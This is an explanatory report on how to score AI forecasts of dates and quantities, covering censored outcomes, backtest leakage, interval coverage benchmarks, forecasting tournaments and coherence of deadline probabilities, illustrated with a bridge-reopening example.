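### Events that have not happened yet

Some of the bridges will still be closed when a tester checks the forecasts. These are censored outcomes, meaning that the event has not happened by the day of the check and will happen later, if at all. They should still be included, even though there is no date to compare with the forecast.

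Suppose 100 cities each closed a bridge like the one in the example on 1 January 2027, and a tester checks them all after 12 months. By then 50 have reopened, 17 of them between June and August. If the tester scores only the reopened bridges, the forecast "summer 2027" will seem to be right 34% of the time (17 of 50), although its true rate is 17% (17 of 100).

The same mistake makes correct forecasts look bad. The average wait among the reopened bridges is 7 months, but the average for all the bridges will be 16.5 months. Every PIT value of the correct distribution therefore falls below 0.5, which makes its predictions look consistently too late. A model that usually predicts dates that are too early would seem better. Waiting until the end of 2030 would help, since only about 4% of the bridges would still be closed, but by then few people would care how well a model from 2027 was calibrated.

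The city might demolish the bridge, so a complete forecast includes the chance that it never reopens. If that chance is 5%, and the original distribution applies otherwise, the 90% quantile moves from October 2029 to August 2030. There is no longer a 95% quantile, because the probability of a reopening approaches 95% without reaching it, so the usual 90% window has no end date. Someone also has to decide in advance what counts as "never", for instance a demolition, or a bridge that is still closed at the end of 2040.

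Asking for probabilities by fixed dates avoids most of these difficulties. With the 5% chance of "never" included, the forecast probability that the bridge will open is about 48% by the end of 2027, 77% by the end of 2028 and 91% by the end of 2030. On 1 January 2028 the tester can compute a Brier score for the 48% forecast, whether or not the bridge has opened.

A tester can also restrict the CRPS to dates that have passed. Gneiting and Raftery describe a version that gives different weights to different thresholds, so the tester can give zero weight to every date after the day of checking and add up the Brier scores for the rest. A bridge that is still closed counts as "not open" on all of those dates. The score doesn't test forecasts for later dates, such as those in 2029, until those dates have passed.

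Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, offers other scores. It grew up around problems like medical trials, in which many patients are still alive when the study ends. One of its scores takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what the tester saw:

- if the bridge reopened at time x: −ln f(x), where f(x) is the forecaster's probability density at x
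- if it was still closed at the day of checking, c: −ln S(c), where S(c) is the forecaster's probability of a wait longer than c

If a bridge is still closed after 12 months, the honest forecaster, who gave that a 50% chance, scores 0.69, while someone who was 95% sure it would reopen by then scores 3.0. The score is proper when the day of checking is fixed, but only for the distribution up to that day and the total probability after it.

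Bridges that closed on different dates will have had different amounts of time to reopen. Say a tester has followed 100 bridges for 12 months and another 100 for only 8. By month 8, 62 of the 200 have reopened, leaving 69% closed. Of the bridges followed for 12 months, 69 were still closed at month 8, and 19 of those reopen by month 12, leaving 72% of the 69 closed. Multiplying the two shares gives the correct estimate that 50% are still closed after a year. Counting reopened bridges would give 81 out of 200 and suggest that 60% stay closed. This multiplication is the Kaplan–Meier method, and the tester can compare its result with the average probability the model gave of reopening within 12 months. The method requires that the length of a bridge's record is unrelated to how its repair is going. If cities stop reporting on projects that are in trouble, the estimate will be too optimistic.

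### When the model already has the answer

The cleanest test is to ask a model about future events, wait, and then score its answers. Because that can take years, researchers often run a backtest, in which they ask about past events as if the date were earlier. A backtest gives results immediately, but they can be misleading if the model's training data, its search results or the choice of questions reveals what happened.

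The choice of questions can leak the answer, much as leaving out closed bridges distorts a score. A backtest dataset by Halawi and colleagues contained questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of the questions in another dataset were trivial for a similar reason. A backtest of bridges that had all reopened by January 2028 would likewise let a model rule out any later date. The remedy is to include only questions whose answer would be known by the day of the test, whatever it turned out to be.

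Search tools leak later information in less obvious ways. Search engines can restrict results by date, but websites update old pages without changing the date on them, and current material appears in sidebars and comments. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted results to before the October announcement. One result dated January mentioned the prize. Rankings can also reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

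*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a backtest with four defences against information from after the forecast date. The system filters searches by date, uses a language model to check the remaining pages for later information, restricts the dates its other tools can reach, and blocks websites that would give the official answer. Such filters can't correct search rankings that depend on later events. A fixed archive of old articles with a simple keyword search is safer, though it may find less.

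Knowledge cutoffs are another weak point, because developers publish them to guide users and don't guarantee that the model has no later information. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and by default the model answered that it had no knowledge of a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When Paleka and colleagues wrote in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November. They couldn't rule out a good guess, since in October newspapers had already discussed a visit. A model's release date is a firmer limit, as long as nobody adds newer facts to its system prompt.

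Some researchers instruct the model to ignore anything after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether this works with three open-weight models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. In one prompt, the date was 15 May 2005. The model received the current American interest rate, growth and inflation, and had to forecast the interest rate a year ahead without using any other knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt had the same figures and instruction but gave the date as 15 February 2030. A model that obeyed the instruction should have produced the same spread of forecasts for both prompts.

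They repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, and also for forecasts of growth and inflation, sampling 100 answers to each prompt. All three models failed, and the differences were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, the models forecast lower interest rates, growth and inflation under the real date than under the fake one, mostly because they took the figures as the start of a recession. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations often showed no sign of later knowledge, so reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable way to spot leakage.

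The test can neither prove leakage nor rule it out. A model may fail because it reacts to the date for other reasons. Qwen3's growth forecasts, for example, varied with the month in the prompt even when the fake dates were all in the future, though Eliseev and Seleznev found that such effects were too small to explain most of the differences.

Another common check compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff, and treats a drop as evidence of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied it to five flagship models, using only ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. The answers could not have been in the models' training data, yet four of the five models scored significantly better on the older questions, which is the pattern the check treats as leakage. Training data is legitimately more informative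 about the months just after the cutoff than about later ones, so scores decline with time even without leakage. Level scores don't show that a backtest is free of leakage, either.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can make a forecast score better than it should. In one model of leakage, the forecast moves a fraction w of the way from the probability the model would have given without leakage to the true answer. This multiplies the error by (1 − w), and the Brier score squares the error, so moving halfway lowers the score by 75% and moving 30% of the way lowers it by 51%. Similarly, a model that partly remembers when a real bridge reopened could give a narrow window that contains the date, and seem both sharp and calibrated.

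Zhang and Stadie measure leakage by looking for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff, or by comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended earlier. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models whose scores had looked suspicious, so a backtest that fails the simple comparison may still be usable. Other researchers try to prevent leakage. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) presents a system that checks the claims in a model's reasoning and regenerates the answer when a claim depends on information from after the cutoff. *TEMPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to keep to the cutoff date in each question.

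The safest backtests use questions that resolved after the models' training ended, together with a frozen archive of earlier news. QuantSightBench did this with articles from January to August 2025 and outcomes from September 2025 to January 2026. Its longest forecasts reach only about five months past the last article, which is too short to check a 90% window like the one for the bridge, which is more than three years wide.

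## How often models' ranges contain the true value

*QuantSightBench* is the best test so far of models' ranges for future quantities. Its 1,000 questions come from news stories, and about a quarter concern business, finance and technology. One was how far the world's silver supply would fall short of demand in 2025 (117.6 million ounces). In the main test, from April 2026, each of 11 models could search an archive of about 320,000 articles before giving a median and a 90% interval.

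No model's intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 (76.4%), GPT-5.4 (75.3%), Claude Opus 4.6 (73.6%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (68.0%), GLM-4.7 (62.7%) and DeepSeek v3.2 (61.5%). Even Gemini's intervals missed about twice as often as they should have, and with this many questions, that gap is too large to be due to chance.

A 90% window for the bridge with the right median but only DeepSeek's coverage would run from 6 to 24 months after the closure, ending in December 2028. With Gemini's coverage, it would end in September 2029. The correct 90% window ends in September 2030.

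### Harder questions and larger numbers

The models gave wider intervals on questions where their estimates were further off, but not wide enough. Across all models, coverage was about 86% on questions with one round of searching and 65% on those with five. Models tend to search again when the first articles don't settle the question, so the number of rounds is a rough measure of difficulty, and the extra searching probably didn't cause the misses.

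Coverage was also worse for very large quantities. Most models had coverage above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, but when it was above 100,000, most were below 65% and several were below 50%. Part of this drop may come from grouping the questions by their true values. Some values are in the top group because they were surprisingly high, and intervals tend to miss such values, so even a calibrated forecaster would have somewhat lower coverage there. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the quantities differ by factors of thousands.

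In a separate comparison, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave intervals at the 80%, 90% and 95% confidence levels. All three widened their intervals as the level rose, unlike the older models that Bahaj and colleagues tested. But at every level, the intervals contained the true value less often than they should have, and the shortfall was largest at the highest levels.

Wide intervals can also have low coverage. Sonnet 4.5's intervals were fairly wide but still missed about a third of the outcomes, so many must have been in the wrong place. GPT-5.1 had nearly the same coverage as GPT-5.4 (74.6%) but a clearly better interval score.

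Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company, but GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-5.1 by only 0.7 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The test predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose coverage may well be higher, but the trend is too uneven to predict by how much.

Some of the questions may also have been too easy. Two of the three published examples are about the yearly climate finance that rich countries had promised to provide by 2035 ($300 billion) and the confirmed deaths in an Air India crash (260). Governments agreed on the first figure in November 2024, and the crash happened in June 2025, so the archive, which runs to August 2025, probably contained both answers. If many questions were like these, coverage on real forecasts is lower than the headline figures.

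### Ranges for existing facts

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested models' ranges for facts that a model can estimate but probably hasn't memorized. Its test, FermiEval, uses questions from Science Olympiad, an American school competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is given as an exponent of ten. For the pennies it is 13, which means about ten trillion.

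Epstein and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model on 500 questions. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. They suggest that models ignore the tails of their own distributions. These models were small and cheap even in 2025, and the larger ones in QuantSightBench did at least respond to the requested level.

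In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) reported the lowest coverage. They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 statistics about personality, health and jobs and give a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did.

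The wording of the questions may explain some of this. One prompt asked for the percentage of people from Germany who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", without defining "extremely high". It also asked for a "95% confidence interval". In survey statistics, that usually covers only sampling error, which may be just a few percentage points. A model that followed this convention would give a narrow range even if its estimate was very uncertain.

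But wording can't explain the differences between models that received the same prompts. Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus's estimates were typically off by about 23% and Haiku's by about 90%, so Haiku needed much wider ranges but didn't give them. Many errors were also in the same direction. On percentages from an American health survey, the median of the models' estimates was 18%, while the median of the true values was 40%.

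Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, avoided the problem with the term "confidence interval" by telling models to describe their uncertainty about the statistic itself. The models, which included GPT-4o, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B, gave a probability distribution for each of 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood.

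Too many of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of the models' distributions, so the estimates tended to be too high. For company finances, too many fell in both the lowest and highest quarters, so the distributions were also too narrow. A bell curve has 80% of its area within 1.3 standard deviations of the mean, but it took about three of the best models' standard deviations to include 80% of the true values for companies. For jobs and salaries, the distributions were too wide.

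Renda and colleagues also compared the models' CRPS, for which lower is better, with that of an estimate based on five random records from the same data. On company finances, o4-mini's CRPS was about the same as the five-record estimate's. On jobs and salaries, where models were underconfident, it was 2.4 times as large. Company funding varies so much that five records are a poor guide to it, but they are a much better guide to salaries. An overconfident model can therefore match the five-record estimate when that estimate is itself poor.

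Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave eleven models a person's sex and a minimum age, and asked at what age that person would die. The models then stated the probability that their answer was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age, and the researchers calculated the actual probability from American life tables.

For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% against an actual probability of 92.0%. Reasoning models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were much better calibrated than the others. Over all four widths, their average confidence was 53.5% and the actual probability was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the six ordinary chat models. This is encouraging, but tables of ages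 at death are publicly available and the models may have seen them in training, so the result may not extend to events such as bridge repairs, for which no such table exists.

### The human record

People also give ranges that are too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa asked people for 50% ranges in a 1969 study, quoted in the blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). Two-thirds of the true values fell outside those ranges, when half should have. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) reports that Alpert and Raiffa pleaded with their participants, "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (fractiles are quantiles).

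Later studies report similar results. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv note that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value about half the time. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2004), Soll and Klayman found that some ranges were only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

Even forecasters with experience and feedback are overconfident. Campbell and Moore studied 16,559 forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists assign probabilities to ranges of growth, inflation and other measures. On average the economists were 53% sure but right 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). When they were 100% sure, they were right two-thirds of the time.

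Economists at the New York Fed used the same survey to compare forecasters' reported uncertainty with the size of their errors. On average the two matched for forecasts up to a year ahead but not for longer ones, according to the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. If the same is true of models, their ranges could contain the true value less often for a repair that may take years than they did in QuantSightBench.

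The studies used different stated confidence levels, so their coverage figures aren't directly comparable. For comparison, the last column gives how many times wider each study's ranges would have to be to reach its stated level, assuming that errors follow a bell curve centred on the middle of the range.

| Test | Stated level | Coverage | Times wider needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *QuantSightBench*, highest model | 90% | 79% | 1.3 |
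| *QuantSightBench*, lowest model | 90% | 62% | 1.9 |
| People's ranges, from McKenzie and colleagues | 90% | about 50% | 2.4 |
| Epstein and colleagues, average | 99% | 65% | 2.8 |
| Hobor and colleagues, highest result | 95% | 44% | 3.4 |
| Hobor and colleagues, lowest result | 95% | 9% | 17 |

The true factors may be larger, because very large errors are more common than a bell curve would produce. For the students in Yaniv and Foster's study, the same calculation gives a factor of about 3.5, but the median student needed a factor of 17.

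Most of the human studies used general-knowledge questions without any way to look things up, while the models in QuantSightBench had a news archive, so the table doesn't show that models are better calibrated than people. A fair comparison requires giving both the same questions. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) describes such a study, which asks people and models for full distributions and checks whether they are narrower than the true ones. Moore registered it in April 2026, and no results seem to be out yet.

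### Results from forecasting tournaments

Models do surprisingly well in forecasting tournaments, given how often their ranges miss. In spring 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a contest for bots built on language models, then compared a team of leading bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters on 99 questions. The bots averaged −1.25 against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative score favours the professionals. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result doesn't show which team was better. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had lost clearly, with a score of −20.03.

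The bots did best on questions that asked for numbers. They led the professionals by 3.47 points on 21 of these, after trailing by 23.2 in 2025. Metaculus warns against relying on such small samples, and it gave no confidence interval for the numeric result. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms.

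The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It extends the comparison to newer questions with a statistical method that it says becomes less reliable over time. It also cautions that the rankings may change as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results are more consistent with equal performance than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that provides forecasts by superforecasters, objected more strongly in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the forecasters worked largely alone and did little updating, although research has found that teams do better than individuals. The company also complained that many questions are more like looking up data than judging a new situation, and that some systems may partly be copying market prices. In earlier ForecastBench results, GPT-4.5's forecasts had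 a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

The human baseline is old, which is a serious weakness, and the institute acknowledges it. But Good Judgment also said that Metaculus's professionals beat models by a large margin in every contest, which was no longer true in spring 2026. Metaculus's comparison doesn't rely on an old baseline, because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season. By November 2026, Alexander put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems.

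### How a strong forecaster can have poor coverage

Newer models aren't the reason the two sets of results differ, because GPT-5.1 appears in both. Metaculus ran its own bots with a simple shared prompt and a news service, and the best of them used GPT-5.1. In QuantSightBench, that model's 90% intervals contained the true value 74.6% of the time.

A forecasting tournament shows who forecasts better, but not whether anyone is calibrated. Suppose the errors in a model's median dates for road repairs have a standard deviation of one month, and its 90% ranges are 2.5 months wide. If the errors are normally distributed, those ranges contain the true date 79% of the time. A person whose errors have a standard deviation of two months gives ranges 6.6 months wide, which contain the true date 90% of the time. The model's expected interval score is about 4.5 and the person's is 8.3. Lower scores are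 better, so the model wins easily despite its overconfidence.

Human experts show a similar pattern. McKenzie and colleagues asked information technology professionals and university students for ranges about the IT industry and about the university. Each group's ranges on its own subject were closer to the truth than the other group's, but also narrower, so they contained the truth no more often.

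Yes-or-no questions often penalize a narrow distribution only slightly. ForecastBench has so far asked for probabilities of events, and 63 of the 99 questions in Metaculus's comparison had yes-or-no answers. For example, a model might have the right median for the bridge's opening date but only half the correct log standard deviation, so that its 90% windows contain the true date 59% of the time. It would still give the correct 50% for "Will the bridge be open by the end of 2027?" For "by the end of 2028", it would give 96% instead of 81%, which would raise its expected Brier score only from 0.16 to 0.18.

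People also seem to be less overconfident when they don't have to produce a range. Soll and Klayman found much less overconfidence when people chose between two answers. In a study that Dorst and Mandelkern cite, people's 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when they gave a single range, and 57% when they gave each end separately. But fixed ranges don't guarantee calibration. The economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters were badly overconfident with them, as were the models that predicted ages at death to within a year.

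Numeric questions on Metaculus require a whole distribution, and the bots did best on those. One likely reason is that the entrants do more than ask a chatbot for a single reply. The winning bot, GreeneiBot2, runs several kinds of news and web research, builds its numeric forecasts from percentiles and combines the results of several runs. None of Metaculus's own simpler bots reached the top ten.

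Metaculus then averaged the distributions of the bots on the team. If one bot predicts that the bridge will reopen after 6 to 12 months and another predicts 18 to 30, their average gives weight to both periods. The variance of this average is at least as large as the average variance of the individual forecasts, and larger when their means differ. Averaging can therefore correct some of the separate bots' overconfidence. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts in the same way, so averaging alone doesn't explain the bots' lead. But because the bots' forecasts were averaged, we can infer little from the team's result about the window a person gets by asking one model once.

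The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026, along with a new round of superforecaster predictions. With both, it could compare the coverage of AI systems and superforecasters on the same future events.

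## How models handle dates, durations and time windows

The tests of models' ranges described so far mainly covered quantities, such as silver shortfalls and salaries. Few studies have asked a model for a range of dates with a stated probability and then counted how often the event fell inside it. Most tests that involve time ask for a single date or a number of days, or for the probability that something will happen within a window the researchers chose. These tests can show how well models predict timing and how their confidence changes with the width of a window, but not whether a model's own 90% windows, such as one for the bridge, would contain the event about 90% of the time.

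### Dating events in disguised news stories

In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five real news stories, including the US TikTok ban and a round of US tariffs. Because a model might remember what had happened, they replaced every name and shifted all the dates in a story by the same number of days, up to 180 in either direction, which preserved the order of events and the gaps between them. Three other models then tried to identify each story, and the researchers used it only after none of the three could confidently name it.

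Each story had 25 cutoff dates. The model read the story up to each date and answered two kinds of question, one about the calendar date of a later event and the other about the probability that an event would happen within a given window.

The score for a date runs from 0 to 100. The formula divides the 90 days after the cutoff into three periods of about 30 days. It draws a band around the true date, extending the model's error in days on each side, and cuts off any part outside the period in which the event happened. The score is the percentage of that period the band doesn't cover. For example, if an event happened on day 10 and the model answered day 15, the band runs from day 5 to day 15 and the score is 67. Answers of day 40 and day 80 would both score 0, because the band would cover the whole period.

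Wang and colleagues say that always guessing the middle of the right period scores about 50. Under their formula, that guess scores at least 50 on every event, and it would average about 62 if the events were spread evenly within each period. A forecaster who knew only the right month could therefore score roughly in the low 60s.

| Model | Score for dates | Score for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
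| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.9 | 62.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.6 | 63.3 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 62.6 | 64.3 |

GPT-5.5 was best at predicting both dates and probabilities, but the next two models were each much better at one than the other. Opus 4.8 came second on dates and tied for last on probabilities. It scored 84.3 on probability questions about things that didn't happen and only 46.4 on those about things that did, so it gave low probabilities too often. This tendency may have hurt its date predictions less because a question that asks for an event's date already implies that the event will happen.

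The probability score is 100 minus the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability and the outcome, with more weight on events soon after the cutoff. Wang and colleagues call it a calibration score, but it doesn't test calibration in the usual sense. It also isn't a proper scoring rule, because it uses the absolute gap, which rewards stating probabilities closer to 0 or 100% than the forecaster believes. The models ranked in the same order under the Brier score and another proper rule, so their ranking doesn't depend on this flaw.

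The hardest probability questions covered the same event over windows that grew from 7 to 90 days. According to Wang and colleagues, models overestimated the probability that whatever dominated the story would continue in the near future. Such a model might assign too high a probability to a bridge reopening within weeks just because its repair was in the news.

Results also varied widely between stories. GPT-5.5 scored 85.4 for dates in the tariff story but 55.6 in the story about a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan, where it scored lowest of the six models. Tariffs often come with official start dates, which may have helped. Five stories are too few to show how well a model dates events in general, and newer models may well do better.

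A single date per event also can't show whether a model's window is well calibrated. Two models that give the same date get the same score, even if their 90% windows would have differed greatly in width. The questions about growing windows could reveal this difference, because a model's answers for one event are points on its predictive distribution. But the published scores average over many events, so they don't show how wide those distributions were.

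### Windows around an age at death

LifeEval, Michael and colleagues' test of ages at death, comes closer to testing a time window. The models were overconfident that the true age lay within one year of their answer and underconfident that it lay within 20 years.

The models' predicted ages at death were mostly good. The best possible guesses would have been within the set number of years only 56.8% of the time, averaged over all the questions, because nobody can know exactly when a person will die. Ten of the eleven models' guesses were within that range between 53.0% and 54.5% of the time, and the smallest model's were 48.4% of the time. The models' main fault was therefore too much confidence in narrow windows.

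This false precision can be measured. A window of one year either side covers three ages, so the actual chance of 9.6% averages about 3% per age. At that rate, the window would need to cover about eleven ages, or five years either side, to justify the average confidence of 34% that the models gave to three.

The models were overconfident because their confidence changed too little with the width of the window. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence rose as the questions became harder. A model that gave the same confidence for every window would score about 1. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six ordinary chat models.

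If the same is true of events, a model will be most overconfident when it predicts a narrow window. A model with nearly the same confidence in "July 2027" and "2027 or 2028" for the bridge could be far too confident in the narrow window and not confident enough in the wide one, even though it has the same knowledge in both cases. However, all eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, and the large gap between the two groups suggests that this tendency is weaker in models that reason before answering.

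### Waiting times and task durations

When an event repeats, the gaps between past occurrences can help a model predict the next one. *Is More Context Always Better?* (Cao, Morishetti and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the number of days between a shopper's past purchases of a type of product, such as milk, and asked them to predict the number of days until the next purchase.

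The language models named the exact day 5% to 7% of the time and came within one day 13% to 17% of the time. Conventional machine-learning models, trained on purchase records, came within one day about 23% of the time but named the exact day less than 10% of the time. An answer of "in six days" with no stated uncertainty was therefore too precise from either kind of model.

Cao and colleagues' results are mixed on whether language models beat simple statistics, such as the median of the shopper's past gaps. They write that the models do, but on both datasets the best simple method had a lower average percentage error than any of the language models.

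Product details and a few summary statistics usually improved the predictions, but further details about the shopper often made them worse. In one dataset, GPT-4o's average percentage error fell from 73% to 67% with the first addition and rose to 77% with the second. Similarly, adding a long history of the bridge to a question may produce a date that seems better informed but is less accurate.

In an earlier test, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025, *Introducing FORECAST*) collected 139 Metaculus questions that asked when events would happen, such as when SpaceX's Starship rocket would reach orbit. They tested small and mostly old models, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2-7B, on 4 to 26 questions each. Twelve of the thirteen models scored 0.97 or higher on a scale where 0 is the exact date and 1 is the worst possible error. The other model scored 0.87, but on only four questions.

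Yuan and colleagues also scored the models' uncertainty, but the models didn't state any time windows. The researchers derived a confidence score from the probabilities of the output tokens and converted it into the width of a bell curve around the predicted date. Token probabilities aren't forecasts of the event, so the width may have had little to do with how uncertain the date was. The results are mainly of historical interest.

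Models also misjudge how long their own work takes. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gave four models 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarizing a text, and asked them to estimate beforehand how many seconds each task would take. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two smaller models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, tended to guess too low, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration.

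GPT-5 also did badly at choosing which of two tasks would take longer. It chose correctly in only two of the 11 pairs in which the task that seemed harder finished sooner. It seems to have judged by difficulty instead of time. Estimates made after the work were no better. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds, and 30 seconds for jobs that had taken ten minutes.

People usually expect to finish their own projects sooner than they do, which psychologists call the planning fallacy, whereas GPT-5 overestimates how long its own work will take. Garikaparthi attributes the models' errors to a gap in what they can learn. Their training text contains plenty about how long tasks take people, but while generating an answer a model has no measure of its own speed or of the time that has passed. GPT-5's long estimates therefore look like the time a person would need for the same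 tasks, and they don't suggest that it would predict too late a finish date for a bridge repair. For projects run by people, a model could even predict dates that are too early, having learned the planning fallacy from optimistic schedules in its training text.

### "By June" and "by December"

A model can also give its forecast as probabilities for a series of deadlines. If the bridge reopens by the end of June 2027, it has also reopened by the end of December, so the probability for December can't be lower than the one for June. The correct figures for the bridge are 19% for June and 50% for December. If a model answers 40% for June and 30% for December, at least one of the two is wrong, and we can tell this before the outcome is known.

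Suppose the model gives the bridge a 40% chance of reopening by June and a 30% chance of reopening by December, and has to bet at those odds. A bettor could sell the model a promise to pay one dollar if the bridge reopens by June for 40 cents, and buy the same promise about December from it for 30 cents, keeping 10 cents. If the bridge reopens by June, each side owes the other a dollar and the payments cancel out. If it reopens between July and December, the bettor gains another dollar. If it is still closed at the end of December, neither side owes anything. A set of bets like this, which makes a profit whatever happens, is called a Dutch book.

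Traders on prediction markets can make money when a later deadline is priced below an earlier one for the same event, which helps keep market prices in order. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) studied Polymarket bets on the same geopolitical event with different deadlines. It compared the prices for each event on each day, and a later deadline was more than two cents cheaper than an earlier one in only 0.6% of the 12,573 sets.

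Such prices also separate whether an event will happen from when. On 21 February 2026, the prices for an American strike on Iran implied a 20% chance by 28 February, 63% by the end of March and 75% by the end of the year. Dividing 20 by 75 gives about 27%, the chance that a strike would come by 28 February if it came that year. The strike came on 28 February. Across all the events, Fan and colleagues found that only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing, which suggests that people who bet on dates also find them hard to predict.

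A language model's answers can contradict each other when it gets each question in a separate conversation. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested the general form of the deadline rule, that an outcome can't be more likely than another outcome it implies. OpenAI's o1-mini clearly broke this rule in 27% of cases built from questions on forecasting platforms and 18% of those built from news articles. It broke an even simpler rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, more than half the time. The rates could be higher or lower for pairs of questions that differ only in their deadline, or for models newer than o1-mini, which dates from 2024.

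*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* used a related rule for running totals. The number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest can't fall, so a forecast for 2035 shouldn't be lower than one for 2030.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models on share returns instead of dates. They asked for the probability that a share's return would fall in various ranges, with each question in its own conversation. One model gave 40.0% to one range, 38.3% to the range next to it and 81.7% to the two combined, although the first two add up to 78.3%. A model could make the same mistake when estimating the chance that an event will happen in the first half of a year, the second half and the whole year.

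The measure of incoherence was the profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked, which ranged from 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Incoherence rose when questions linked the returns on several days, and some irrelevant details in the prompt increased it tenfold.

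Failing a coherence test shows that something is wrong with a model's forecasts, but passing is only weak evidence that they are good. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly coherent. A model that gave a 100% chance to the bridge reopening on 14 July 2027 would pass every such test. Making forecasts coherent doesn't necessarily improve them, either. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's probabilities to fit some of the rules, its answers became more consistent with those rules but not reliably more accurate.

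### The model's sense of today's date

Many date forecasts add an expected wait to today's date. A model that is wrong about today's date can therefore forecast the wrong date even when it is right about the wait. For example, a model that expects a bridge repair to take six months, but wrongly assumes it is early 2026, could predict that the bridge will reopen in summer 2026, before it has closed.

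A model can also use today's date to work out how long an event has failed to happen. Suppose the bridge is still closed on 1 January 2028. On the day it closed, it had a 69% chance of reopening by the end of June 2028. That chance is now 39%, because the faster repairs are no longer possible, and the median reopening date has moved from January to September 2028. A model that ignored the year that had passed would predict a reopening date that was much too early.

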